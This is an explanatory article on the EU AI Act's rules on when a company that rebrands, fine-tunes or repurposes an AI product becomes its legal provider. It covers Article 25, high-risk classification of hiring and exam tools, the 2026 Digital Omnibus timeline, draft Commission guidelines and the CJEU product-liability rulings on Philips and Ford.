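# When changing, rebranding or repurposing an AI product makes a company its legal provider

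## How European law divides duties between makers and users of AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. Most of its duties fall on the *provider*, roughly the company that makes an AI product, or has it made, and supplies it under its own name. A company that only uses the product in its work is a *deployer* and has much lighter duties. A customer who alters a product after buying it may legally become its provider and take on duties that lawmakers designed for manufacturers.

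Take an online furniture shop that buys a customer-service chatbot from a software company. Over a year the shop makes four small changes. It puts its own logo on the chat window. Its personnel department starts pasting in CVs and asking for a ranking of job applicants. Its engineers train the underlying model further on old customer emails, and later they add a feature that lets the chatbot approve refunds. Nobody at the shop thinks of this as building an AI product. Yet a different rule governs each change:

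- For the logo, the general definition of a provider decides, unless the product is already in the Act's "high-risk" class, where Article 25(1)(a) takes over.
- The ranking of applicants is a change of purpose under Article 25(1)(c).
- Further training of the model falls under a separate chapter on general-purpose models, where the Commission uses the amount of computation as its yardstick.
- The refund feature would matter under Article 25(1)(b) only if the chatbot were already high-risk, because that rule covers "substantial modifications" of high-risk products.

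### The terms

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. An *AI system* (Article 3(1)), such as the shop's chatbot, is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A *general-purpose AI model* (Article 3(63)) is a trained model that can do a wide range of tasks competently and that developers can build into many different systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini as examples. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system.

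*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on additional data, which adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights. An *open-weight* model is one whose developer has published its weights, so that others can download and run it. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Regulators count the FLOP used in training as a rough measure of how large a model is or how much someone has changed it. The Commission calls a company that changes someone else's general-purpose model a *downstream modifier*.

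Under Article 3(3), a company is a *provider* if it meets two conditions. It must develop an AI system or model, or have one developed. It must also place the system or model on the market, or put the system into service, under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. *Placing on the market* (Article 3(9)) means first supplying a system or model on the EU market in the course of business. *Putting into service* (Article 3(11)) means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer or for the company's own use. A company that builds a tool only for its own staff is therefore also a provider. Only systems can be put into service, so the definition has no equivalent of in-house use for models.

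A *deployer* (Article 3(4)) is any person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in a personal, non-professional activity. One company can be both, as the builder of an in-house tool is. Location offers little shelter. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current law, Article 2 covers providers anywhere in the world who supply the EU market. It also covers providers and deployers outside the Union when people use the system's output inside it. (The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has its own pair of roles, controller and processor, and a company's role under one law does not settle its role under the other.)

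*Intended purpose* (Article 3(12)) is the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Any later change of use is therefore judged against the vendor's own documents. If the software company sold the shop a tool "for answering customer enquiries", using it to rank job applicants falls outside the intended purpose, even if the tool does it well.

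Whether a system is *high-risk* depends mainly on that purpose. Article 6 has two routes into the class:

- Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party check before sale. Lifts and toys are on the Annex I list.
- Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, credit and law enforcement.

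The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment as examples of high-risk AI. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk. Most customer-service chatbots fall well outside that class, but a shop's chatbot could fall under Annex III if the personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants.

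### What a provider owes and what a deployer owes

For a high-risk system, Article 16 of the Act lists the provider's duties and Article 26 lists the deployer's. The first item in Article 16 includes all the technical requirements of Articles 8 to 15, so the list is longer than it looks in *Article 16*, part of an annotated copy of the law published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The table compares the two lists by subject.

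| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Run a continuous process to identify and reduce risks (Article 9) | Monitor the system in use; if it presents a risk, suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority |
| Data | Train, validate and test on data that meet quality criteria (Article 10) | Make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
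| Documents | Write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance (Article 11), and instructions for use (Article 13) | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Assign competent, trained people with authority to do so |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging (Article 12) and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
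| Before launch or use | Carry out a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system (Articles 43 and 47 to 49) | As an employer, inform affected workers and their representatives; as a public authority, check and complete registration |
| Afterwards | Monitor the system on the market, correct faults and report serious incidents (Articles 20, 72 and 73) | Report serious incidents at once to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities |
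| Organisation | Maintain a quality management system (Article 17) | No equivalent |
| People affected | Supply the information that deployers need | Tell people that a high-risk system is making, or helping to make, decisions about them |

A *conformity assessment* (Article 3(20)) is the process of demonstrating that the system meets the technical requirements. The provider must complete it before the system goes on sale or into use, and it is the provider's largest duty that has no counterpart for deployers. Article 27 places a heavy duty on some deployers. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority of the result.

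An employer that buys a finished hiring system is a deployer, and must train the people who oversee the system, monitor its performance and tell applicants about it. Nearly all of a deployer's duties concern its own conduct, which it can change by instructing its staff. A provider's duties concern the product itself, including how its developers chose the training data, what tests they ran and which failures they already knew about. A furniture shop that takes on these duties must document choices that another company made, perhaps years earlier. Amendments of July 2026 oblige the original provider to help in many such cases.

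A deployer that becomes a provider has more duties it can breach, but the maximum fine is the same in both roles. Under Article 99(4), a breach of Article 16 (provider duties) or Article 26 (deployer duties) can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a shop with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000. The 2026 amendments extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business definition.

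Fines for prohibited practices, such as social scoring, can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, and fines for giving false information to the authorities can reach €7.5 million or 1%. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%. National authorities do most of the enforcement for AI systems, but the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

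### When someone else becomes the provider

Article 25(1) moves the provider's duties for high-risk systems to another company. It applies to any "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party", so a reseller can trigger it as easily as a user can. In the consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 25*, the triggers are that such a company does one of the following:

- (a) it puts its "name or trademark on a high-risk AI system" that is already on the market or in service;
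- (b) it makes "a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system" already on the market or in service, and the system remains high-risk;
- (c) it modifies "the intended purpose of an AI system" that was not high-risk, in such a way that the system becomes high-risk.

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the technical requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

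All three triggers require the system to be high-risk either before or after the change. If the shop's chatbot only ever answers questions about sofas, Article 25 does not apply. Under the ordinary definition in Article 3(3), the shop is then the provider if it developed the system or had it developed, and supplied it or put it into service under its own name. Article 25 does not cover general-purpose models either. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, describes a separate "materiality threshold" for companies that modify them, and a company whose modification exceeds it is responsible only for that modification.

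Who counts as the provider matters even for a furniture shop's chatbot. Under Article 50, the provider of a system that talks to people must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. These transparency duties already apply, unlike the high-risk duties, and breaches carry the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

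### What applies now and what comes later

The dates changed in the summer of 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bears the date 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Its recitals, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), blame the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. With the changes, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs as follows:

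- 2 February 2025: the definitions, the duty to support staff's understanding of AI, and most of the prohibitions.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of general-purpose model providers. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- 2 August 2026: the transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine model providers. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.
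- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, hiring among them. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for AI in products under Annex I, a year later than first planned.

Article 25 does not apply until the postponed dates. The amended Article 113(c), which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, except Article 6(5) on guidelines. Section 3 contains Articles 16, 25 and 26. The 2026 changes to Article 25's wording are in force, but no company can yet become a provider through it. A shop that ranks job applicants with its chatbot today does not have the Article 16 duties, though data protection and discrimination law still apply to it.

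Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 177 of the original Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A private employer whose hiring system is in service in November 2027 can therefore keep using it outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. The exemption for unchanged systems gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes to old systems, even changes that would improve them.

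### Guidance that has and has not appeared

The Act's wording leaves a good deal open, above all how big a change must be to count as a substantial modification. The Commission has a mandate under Article 96 to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. In the European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, it promised both sets in the course of 2026, along with nine others. Progress has been uneven:

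- The guidelines on transparency came out on 20 July 2026, as Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reported.
- The guidelines on high-risk classification have reached a consultation draft, which Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* summarises (Latvijas Banka is Latvia's central bank).
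- The AI Office was still developing the sets on the value chain and on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank. Neither appears to have come out by early December, even as a draft.

Technical standards have also been delayed. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

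The Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk rules only once standards and guidance were available, but CERRE notes that Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. The provider's duties will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 to companies that rebrand, retrain or repurpose a hiring tool, even if there is still no official guidance on when such a change makes them the provider. For now, the Act and its recitals are the only official text on Article 25. The detailed interpretations come from law firms, academics and think tanks, and are not legally binding.

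## A general chatbot used to rank job applicants

Article 25(1)(c) applies when a customer changes what an AI system is for, even if the software stays as the vendor supplied it. In CERRE's example, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant, a chat product built on a general-purpose model and sold for many kinds of work. The vendor does not supply it as a high-risk system. The company then builds a small program that uses the assistant through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The program sends a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template (instructions written in advance), and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. CERRE concludes that the company has become the provider of a high-risk system.

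### Why a new purpose is enough

The conclusion takes five steps:

1. The assistant is an AI system that is already on the market. Article 25(1)(c) expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.
2. The assistant has not so far counted as high-risk.
3. The company changes the intended purpose from general assistance to the selection of job applicants.
4. The new purpose is in Annex III. Point 4(a) lists systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular for targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.
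5. None of the exceptions in Article 6(3) applies, so the assistant, as the company now uses it, is high-risk.

From 2 December 2027 such a company will owe the provider's full set of duties.

Step 4 is easy here. The fullest official reading of Annex III is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. The Commission counts scoring and ranking as evaluation of a candidate. The output only has to appreciably influence the hiring decision, not settle it. One of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles CERRE's tool, is software that compares CVs with a job description and produces a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit". The Commission classes this software as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

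A company cannot avoid the high-risk class just by having a person make the final choice. The European Commission reasons that the class depends on the system's purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that oversight took a system out of the class.

Step 3 is difficult because Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the *provider* specifies in its documents, and an employer who ranks applicants has not changed those documents. Perhaps the employer has only misused the product. The Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. A deployer who misuses a high-risk system breaches the duty to follow the instructions, but remains a deployer.

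DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says that the user of a multi-purpose tool decides its specific use and therefore defines its intended purpose for regulatory purposes. That must be right in some cases, or Article 25(1)(c) would never apply to anyone, but it does not settle when misuse becomes a new purpose. For a high-risk system, as CERRE points out, the original conformity assessment gives a baseline for judging later changes, but a general assistant has none.

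A sensible test would be whether the company has made the new use a standing practice. Prompt templates, tools that recruiters must use and internal guides to those tools resemble the instructions and technical documents that Article 3(12) mentions. A recruiter who once pastes a CV into the chatbot produces no such material. But neither the Act nor the Commission's draft contains this test.

A company that builds its own tool around a chatbot may be the provider under the ordinary definition in Article 3(3), regardless of Article 25. If its program, template and interface together make up a new AI system, the company has developed that system and put it into service for its own use. The same definition applies to a company that builds its tool directly on a bare model, which Article 25 does not cover. Article 25(1)(c) therefore matters most to companies that use an assistant with little or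 no change.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system with an Annex III purpose stays out of the high-risk class if its provider can show that it meets one of four conditions. The system must be intended to do one of the following:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task;
- (b) improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
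- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

All four conditions are meant to cover systems that do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. Recital 53 explains this as having no impact on the substance of the decision, and therefore none on its outcome. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly and allows no separate test of whether a system is dangerous, so an employer cannot argue that its ranking tool falls outside the class because it is accurate and harmless.

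CERRE's tool meets none of the four conditions. The Commission considers that software does more than a narrow procedural task if it scores or ranks its input, or labels it "useful" or "less useful". Output can count as preparatory if it gives the person deciding general background, but a recommendation about a particular case does not. Conditions (b) and (c) require that a person has already completed a judgement, and a shortlist is produced before that.

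Under Article 6(3), a system with a purpose listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, whether or not it meets any of the four conditions. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability. Ranking applicants by how well they would do the job closely fits this definition. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) notes that AI systems for recruitment and credit assessment usually profile people in some way, and warns that the exceptions may be narrower than many providers expect.

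The Commission's draft has a long list of recruitment examples, which is also on the Commission's website for the Act. The table shows which category some of them fall into.

| What the tool does | Commission's draft view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks CVs or sorts candidates into "high fit" and "low fit" | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the shortlist |
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk | It carries out the core of the evaluation |
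| Drafts a job description and works out the required qualifications itself | High-risk | It can affect who has a chance of the job |
| Drafts a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Extracts information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | Limited function with no material effect on selection |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | Confirms a fact and assesses nothing else |
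| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Audits past hiring decisions on anonymised data | Exempt | Concerns only completed decisions |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy | Outside Annex III | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

The provider of an exempt system must write down why the exception applies and register the system in an EU database. These duties don't apply to providers of systems outside Annex III. It is unclear who must meet them when an employer gives a general assistant an exempt task, such as filing CVs. The assistant has not become high-risk, so Article 25(1)(c) has not made the employer a provider, and the vendor may not know about the new task. The European Commission describes the self-assessment only as a job for the provider. It would still be sensible for the employer to keep a short written assessment, since an authority that disagreed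 would ask the employer for its reasons.

DLA Piper reads the test as one of actual influence, so what recruiters do with the output matters, whatever the vendor calls the tool. It considers a system more likely to be high-risk if it produces an output for each individual, contributes to the substance of a decision, and operates in the same decision context, such as recruitment. The Commission starts more formally, by asking what tasks the provider intends the system to perform and under what conditions. But its example of a background-check tool supports DLA Piper's reading. In that example, a caseworker formally reviews each file, but in practice the tool's risk scores heavily influence who advances, and the Commission counts this as material influence.

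### HR staff who summarise CVs

In a harder variant from CERRE, a company licenses the assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider.

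Summaries are the easier half. An adviser's article on Mondaq, a professional commentary site, lists summarising documents among the limited functions that may fall outside the high-risk rules. That may well be right, but none of the Commission's recruitment examples is about summaries. The nearest are the CV database, which is exempt, and software that displays an unaltered employment history, which the Commission thinks may be outside Annex III. A summary does alter the history, because a language model that reduces three pages to five lines has to leave things out. An applicant whose most relevant job is left out is worse off if the recruiter reads only the summary. A summary that recruiters read alongside the CV probably counts as preparatory, but the exemption is much less safe if they read 400 summaries instead of 400 CVs.

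Whether a comparison of applicants is acceptable depends on what staff ask the assistant. The European Commission accepts sorting degrees into standard categories if the sorting carries no evaluative weight, and a table of degrees and years of experience should be acceptable on the same basis. An employee who asks "Which of these candidates is strongest on customer service?" is requesting an assessment of suitability. The answer evaluates named people on their personal qualities, so the profiling bar also applies. An employee can move from one kind of request to the other within a single conversation, and the software does not mark the change.

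Another question is whose purpose this is, since no manager decided to use the assistant for selection and a few employees drifted into it. CERRE wants the AI Office to address this kind of drift. It worries that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's proportionate design. The think tank's series had support or input from companies including Microsoft, whose Copilot is an assistant of this kind. The objection is still serious, because a company with 5,000 employees cannot do a conformity assessment every time someone in HR writes a new prompt.

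If only a deliberate decision by management counted as adopting a new purpose, employers would have a reason not to find out what their recruiters were doing. The ranking also harms a rejected applicant just as much if nobody in management approved it. What the company knew and tolerated therefore seems a better test than what it formally decided. If an employer forbids ranking, checks occasionally and finds one breach, the breach looks like misuse. But an employer that knows its recruiters rank candidates this way every week, and lets them continue, has in substance adopted a new purpose.

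### Teachers who draft exam questions

In CERRE's university example, teaching staff use the assistant to draft assignments and exam questions from their course materials. They also have it write sample solutions, which they use to mark students' answers by hand. Education is another Annex III area, and point 3(b) covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes. CERRE regards the link between the staff's use and that purpose as uncertain.

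The European Commission's draft suggests fairly clearly that the role does not change. The Commission reads point 3(b) as covering only systems that contribute to a final grade or qualification, not tutoring or ongoing feedback. An assistant that drafts questions does not evaluate anyone or handle students' work, and the profiling bar cannot apply because no personal data are involved.

The examples for point 3(c), which concerns the level of education a person may enter, include a close parallel. The Commission exempts a tool that takes a student's education and work history and generates questions a teacher can use to assess the student's readiness. Exam drafting, unlike that tool's work, does not involve information about an individual, so it should be easier to exempt.

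Sample solutions are closer to high-risk use, because a mistake in one can lower every student's marks, but the teacher still compares the answers and awards the grade. If the teacher uploads students' scripts and asks the assistant to propose marks, the use matches one of the Commission's clear high-risk examples, a grading system for work that counts towards a final evaluation. A university that did this regularly would be in the same position as the employer with the ranked shortlist.

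The Commission exempts a tool that checks a finished exam for ambiguous wording because the teacher has already written the exam and the tool does not change its core content. An assistant that writes the exam from scratch cannot rely on condition (b), so the university would have to argue that drafting is preparatory, under condition (d), or that drafting is not an evaluation at all.

### An agent that starts choosing candidates

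In CERRE's last variant, a vendor turns the assistant into an AI agent, which can plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out. A company connects the agent to its internal systems. The agent may then do something that would be high-risk in a purpose-built tool, although nobody deployed it for that.

Suppose a manager tells the agent to arrange interviews next week for a warehouse job with 60 applications and eight free slots. Scheduling interviews is on the Commission's exempt list, but the agent also has to choose which eight people to interview, and that is selection, even though the manager may never have thought of it as a ranking.

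The European Commission would judge the setup as a whole. Where several AI systems work together and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, it treats them as a single system. The same applies to agents, and a component that looks procedural on its own can't rely on Article 6(3) when it is part of such a system. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the aim is to stop vendors from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system's functions. *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, also highlights how the Commission treats complex and interconnected systems.

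However, the principle applies only if the linked actions together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose, and in the warehouse example it is hard to say who intended one. The employer more likely did if someone gave the agent access to the applicant database and the recruiters' mailboxes, since there are few other reasons to do so. The vendor may have if its sales material presents the agent as able to handle hiring. But if the vendor clearly excluded hiring, and the employer gave the agent only general access and a vague instruction, then on a literal reading nobody intended the selection and there is no high-risk system. CERRE comments that Article 25(1)(c) "is not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

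That gap is a defect, because the more an agent does without instructions, the weaker the evidence of anyone's intention. The Commission could narrow the gap by treating access to recruitment data as evidence of purpose, but it has not proposed this in the draft.

### When the vendor's wording makes the assistant high-risk

All these cases assume that the assistant was not high-risk when the customer got it (step 2). Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines puts that in doubt for many general assistants. It covers systems that the vendor's materials present as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". The materials include instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales material and technical documentation. If these materials do not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as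 part of its intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote it. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. This standard could be hard for many current vendors to meet. DLA Piper notes that many advertise their general assistants for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to Annex III.

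Article 25(1)(c) covers only a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". If the assistant was high-risk from the start, an employer who ranks applicants with it is using it for a purpose it already had, and has not turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The following table shows the consequences for an employer who uses the assistant as supplied, without building a tool around it.

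| Vendor's materials | Assistant's status under paragraph 12 | Employer who adopts it for ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude high-risk uses everywhere, clearly and consistently | Not high-risk | Provider, under Article 25(1)(c) |
| Make broad claims and exclude nothing | High-risk | Probably a deployer |
| Exclude hiring in the terms of service, but show CV screening in the sales material | High-risk | Probably a deployer, though in breach of contract |

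Two employers could therefore type the same prompt into equally capable assistants and have different legal roles, because one vendor wrote its documents more carefully than the other. Under Article 25(2), a vendor that has clearly ruled out turning its assistant into a high-risk system also need not help the new provider. An employer who plans to use a general assistant for hiring would be wise to keep dated copies of the vendor's terms and sales pages, because they may change after the purchase. If a vendor rules out hiring but leaves credit scoring open, the assistant is already high-risk, so an employer who uses it for hiring would come under the rule on substantial modification instead.

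As the deployer in the table, the employer would have lighter duties than a provider, but it would still have to follow the vendor's instructions for use. A vendor that never regarded its assistant as high-risk will have done no conformity assessment and written no instructions for ranking applicants. In practice, the employer would have to stop using the assistant to rank applicants or find another product.

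The table also depends on what "classified" means. Providers assess their own systems under the supervision of national authorities, so a vendor might wrongly treat its assistant as not high-risk. If "classified" refers to the vendor's decision, the assistant has not been classified as high-risk, and Article 25(1)(c) still makes the employer the provider. If it refers to the assistant's correct legal status, the employer is a deployer. The second reading seems better, because Article 6 sets out when a system *is* high-risk, and a vendor should not be able to pass its duties to customers by making a mistake. But the European Commission only repeats the wording in paragraph 14 and leaves the details to its separate guidelines on Article 25.

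### Is paragraph 12 right?

The best argument for giving the vendor the provider's duties comes from the definition of intended purpose, which expressly includes promotional and sales materials. A vendor that shows CV screening in its advertising has specified that use, even if its terms of service exclude it. Without such a rule, vendors could sell to hiring departments and leave them with the legal duties. The rule also puts the duties on the company that chose the training method and can test the product, rather than on an employer that may have no expertise in AI. A vendor can avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses and keeping its marketing consistent with that exclusion.

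The argument against it is strongest where the vendor has said nothing about hiring. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider intends "as specified in" its documents, and silence is hard to read as a specification. The Commission separates the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse in paragraph 10 of its draft, but in paragraph 12 it relies partly on what is foreseeable to establish the intended purpose. A footnote in the draft also says that software for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it could in theory assess an offer from a self-employed person. The two passages are compatible, since that software has a defined purpose and a general assistant does not, but the footnote shows that capability alone is not supposed to be enough to make a system high-risk.

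Article 25(1)(c) provides a further argument because it names general-purpose AI systems. Lawmakers evidently expected such systems to start outside the high-risk class and enter it when a customer gave them a new purpose. Under paragraph 12, that can happen only to assistants whose vendors thoroughly exclude high-risk uses. Other vendors would face a large burden, because Annex III covers eight areas, from border control to exam grading, and they could hardly test one assistant for all of them. Most would presumably write better exclusions, and the duties would then return to the customers whom the rule might have spared.

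A court could accept paragraph 12 for vendors that promote a high-risk use but reject it for vendors that don't mention one. That would follow the text of Article 3(12) more closely than accepting or rejecting the paragraph for both.

DLA Piper does not criticize paragraph 12 but writes that it "effectively creates a presumption" that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that this "may set a high bar" for vendors. The firm also thinks the draft largely confirms that a customer who directs a general tool to a high-risk use is responsible. These two views are hard to reconcile if Article 25(1)(c) excludes systems that are already high-risk, and the firm does not say which role the customer would then have.

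The guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national market surveillance authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, advises companies that depart from it to keep a record of their reasons.

Secure Privacy reports that the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission has promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the May wording of paragraph 12 is still the latest.

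## Putting one's own name on someone else's product

A company can take over a maker's legal responsibility just by putting its own name on a product, without changing the product or its purpose. Since 1985, European product liability law, which entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products, has counted as a "producer" any company that presents itself as one through its name or trade mark. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), on a coffee machine and a car, show how far that rule goes and are the closest thing to case law on Article 25(1)(a) of the AI Act.

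### The coffee machine and the car

A consumer in Finland bought a Philips Saeco coffee machine that caused a fire the next day. The home insurer, Fennia, paid €58,879.10 and sued Koninklijke Philips to recover the money. Philips argued that it was not the producer, because its subsidiary Saeco had made the machine in Romania. The machine and its packaging carried both the Philips and the Saeco logos, which Philips had registered as trade marks. The CE marking showed the Saeco logo, an Italian address and the words "Made in Romania", so a careful buyer could have guessed that Philips was not the manufacturer.

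The district court held Philips liable, the appeal court disagreed, and the Finnish Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether the logo was enough or Philips also had to present itself as the producer in some other way. In *Keskinäinen Vakuutusyhtiö Fennia v Koninklijke Philips NV* (2022), the CJEU held that the logo is enough. The definition of "producer" separates companies that take part in manufacturing from companies that present themselves as the producer, and the latter need no part in making the product. Because the list of liable persons is exhaustive, national courts can't add further conditions. The CJEU also relied on the purpose of the rule, which is to spare consumers the search for the real maker. It reasoned that a company that puts its name on a product uses its reputation to make the product more attractive, which justifies holding it liable.

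The Finnish court had suggested that the producer is the person best placed to prevent similar damage. The CJEU considered this irrelevant, since several companies can be producers of the same product and the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Philips and Saeco could settle between themselves how to share the cost. In *The ECJ and the wide circle of quasi-manufacturers*, the German law firm reuschlaw concludes that having its mark on a product can be enough to make a company strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, even if the actual manufacturer's name is on the product too.

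The CJEU's *Ford Italia SpA v ZP and Stracciari SpA* (2024) extended the rule to a supplier that had not put any mark on the product. A driver bought a Ford from an Italian dealer, and its airbag failed in an accident in 2001. Ford WAG had built the car in Germany, and Ford Italia, from the same group, had distributed it. Ford Italia pointed out that its invoice named Ford WAG as the producer. The CJEU held that a supplier still counts as a producer if the distinctive part of its name matches both the manufacturer's name and the mark on the car. Such a supplier benefits from the buyer's trust in the name just as if it had put the mark on the car itself. It can still try to recover the money from the manufacturer under national law.

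### A hiring system under a staffing firm's logo

Suppose a vendor sells a system that ranks job applicants, and a staffing firm offers the same system to employers under its own logo. The system is already high-risk because of its purpose, so Article 25(1)(a) makes the staffing firm its provider, even if the firm has not changed any code. *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a similar case in which a financial company puts its logo on a credit-scoring tool. The article notes that the company takes on the provider's duties even if the original provider did all the rebranding.

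From 2 December 2027, the staffing firm will have all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, for software that another company wrote. It will have to vouch for the vendor's training data and correct faults that employers report, and it may need the vendor's help to do so.

Under Article 25(2), the vendor is then no longer a provider of "that specific AI system", though it must cooperate with the staffing firm. The word "specific" suggests that the vendor remains the provider of the version it sells under its own name. If so, the two companies would have to assess almost identical software separately.

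Some vendors build "white-label" products solely for other companies to brand. *Zooming in on AI*, an article by another law firm, A&O Shearman, raises the possibility that the creator of such a product is not a provider, because it has never marketed the product under its own name. If so, the staffing firm could be the provider under the ordinary definition in Article 3(3), at least if it had the system developed. The vendor could then argue that Article 25(2) does not oblige it to help, because that paragraph binds the provider that first placed the system on the market. The staffing firm would have to rely on Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers.

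Three situations are less clear.

- **A logo on an internal tool.** Article 25(1)(a) applies to deployers too, so an employer that displays its logo at the top of a bought hiring system has, read literally, put its name on a high-risk system. The reasoning in *Fennia* points the other way, because the employer is not selling the system and isn't using its reputation to attract buyers. That seems the better view, but the wording contains no such limit. A cautious employer would leave the vendor's name on the software.
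- **A sales subsidiary that shares the vendor's name.** If *Ford Italia* carried over to the AI Act, a vendor's Italian sales company could become the provider of every system it sold. The developer would then cease to be the provider, and the duties would pass from its engineers to a sales office. In product liability law, a broad reading only adds a second company that the consumer can sue. A court should be slower to adopt it where it removes the first.
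- **An older system with a new logo.** A logo is hardly the significant change of design that ends the exemption for older systems under Article 111(2), so a staffing firm that rebrands such a system in 2028 could argue that it has no provider duties. An authority might reply that the branded version is a new system.

### What a contract can shift

Article 25(1)(a) applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". The rules on substantial modification and change of purpose contain no similar wording.

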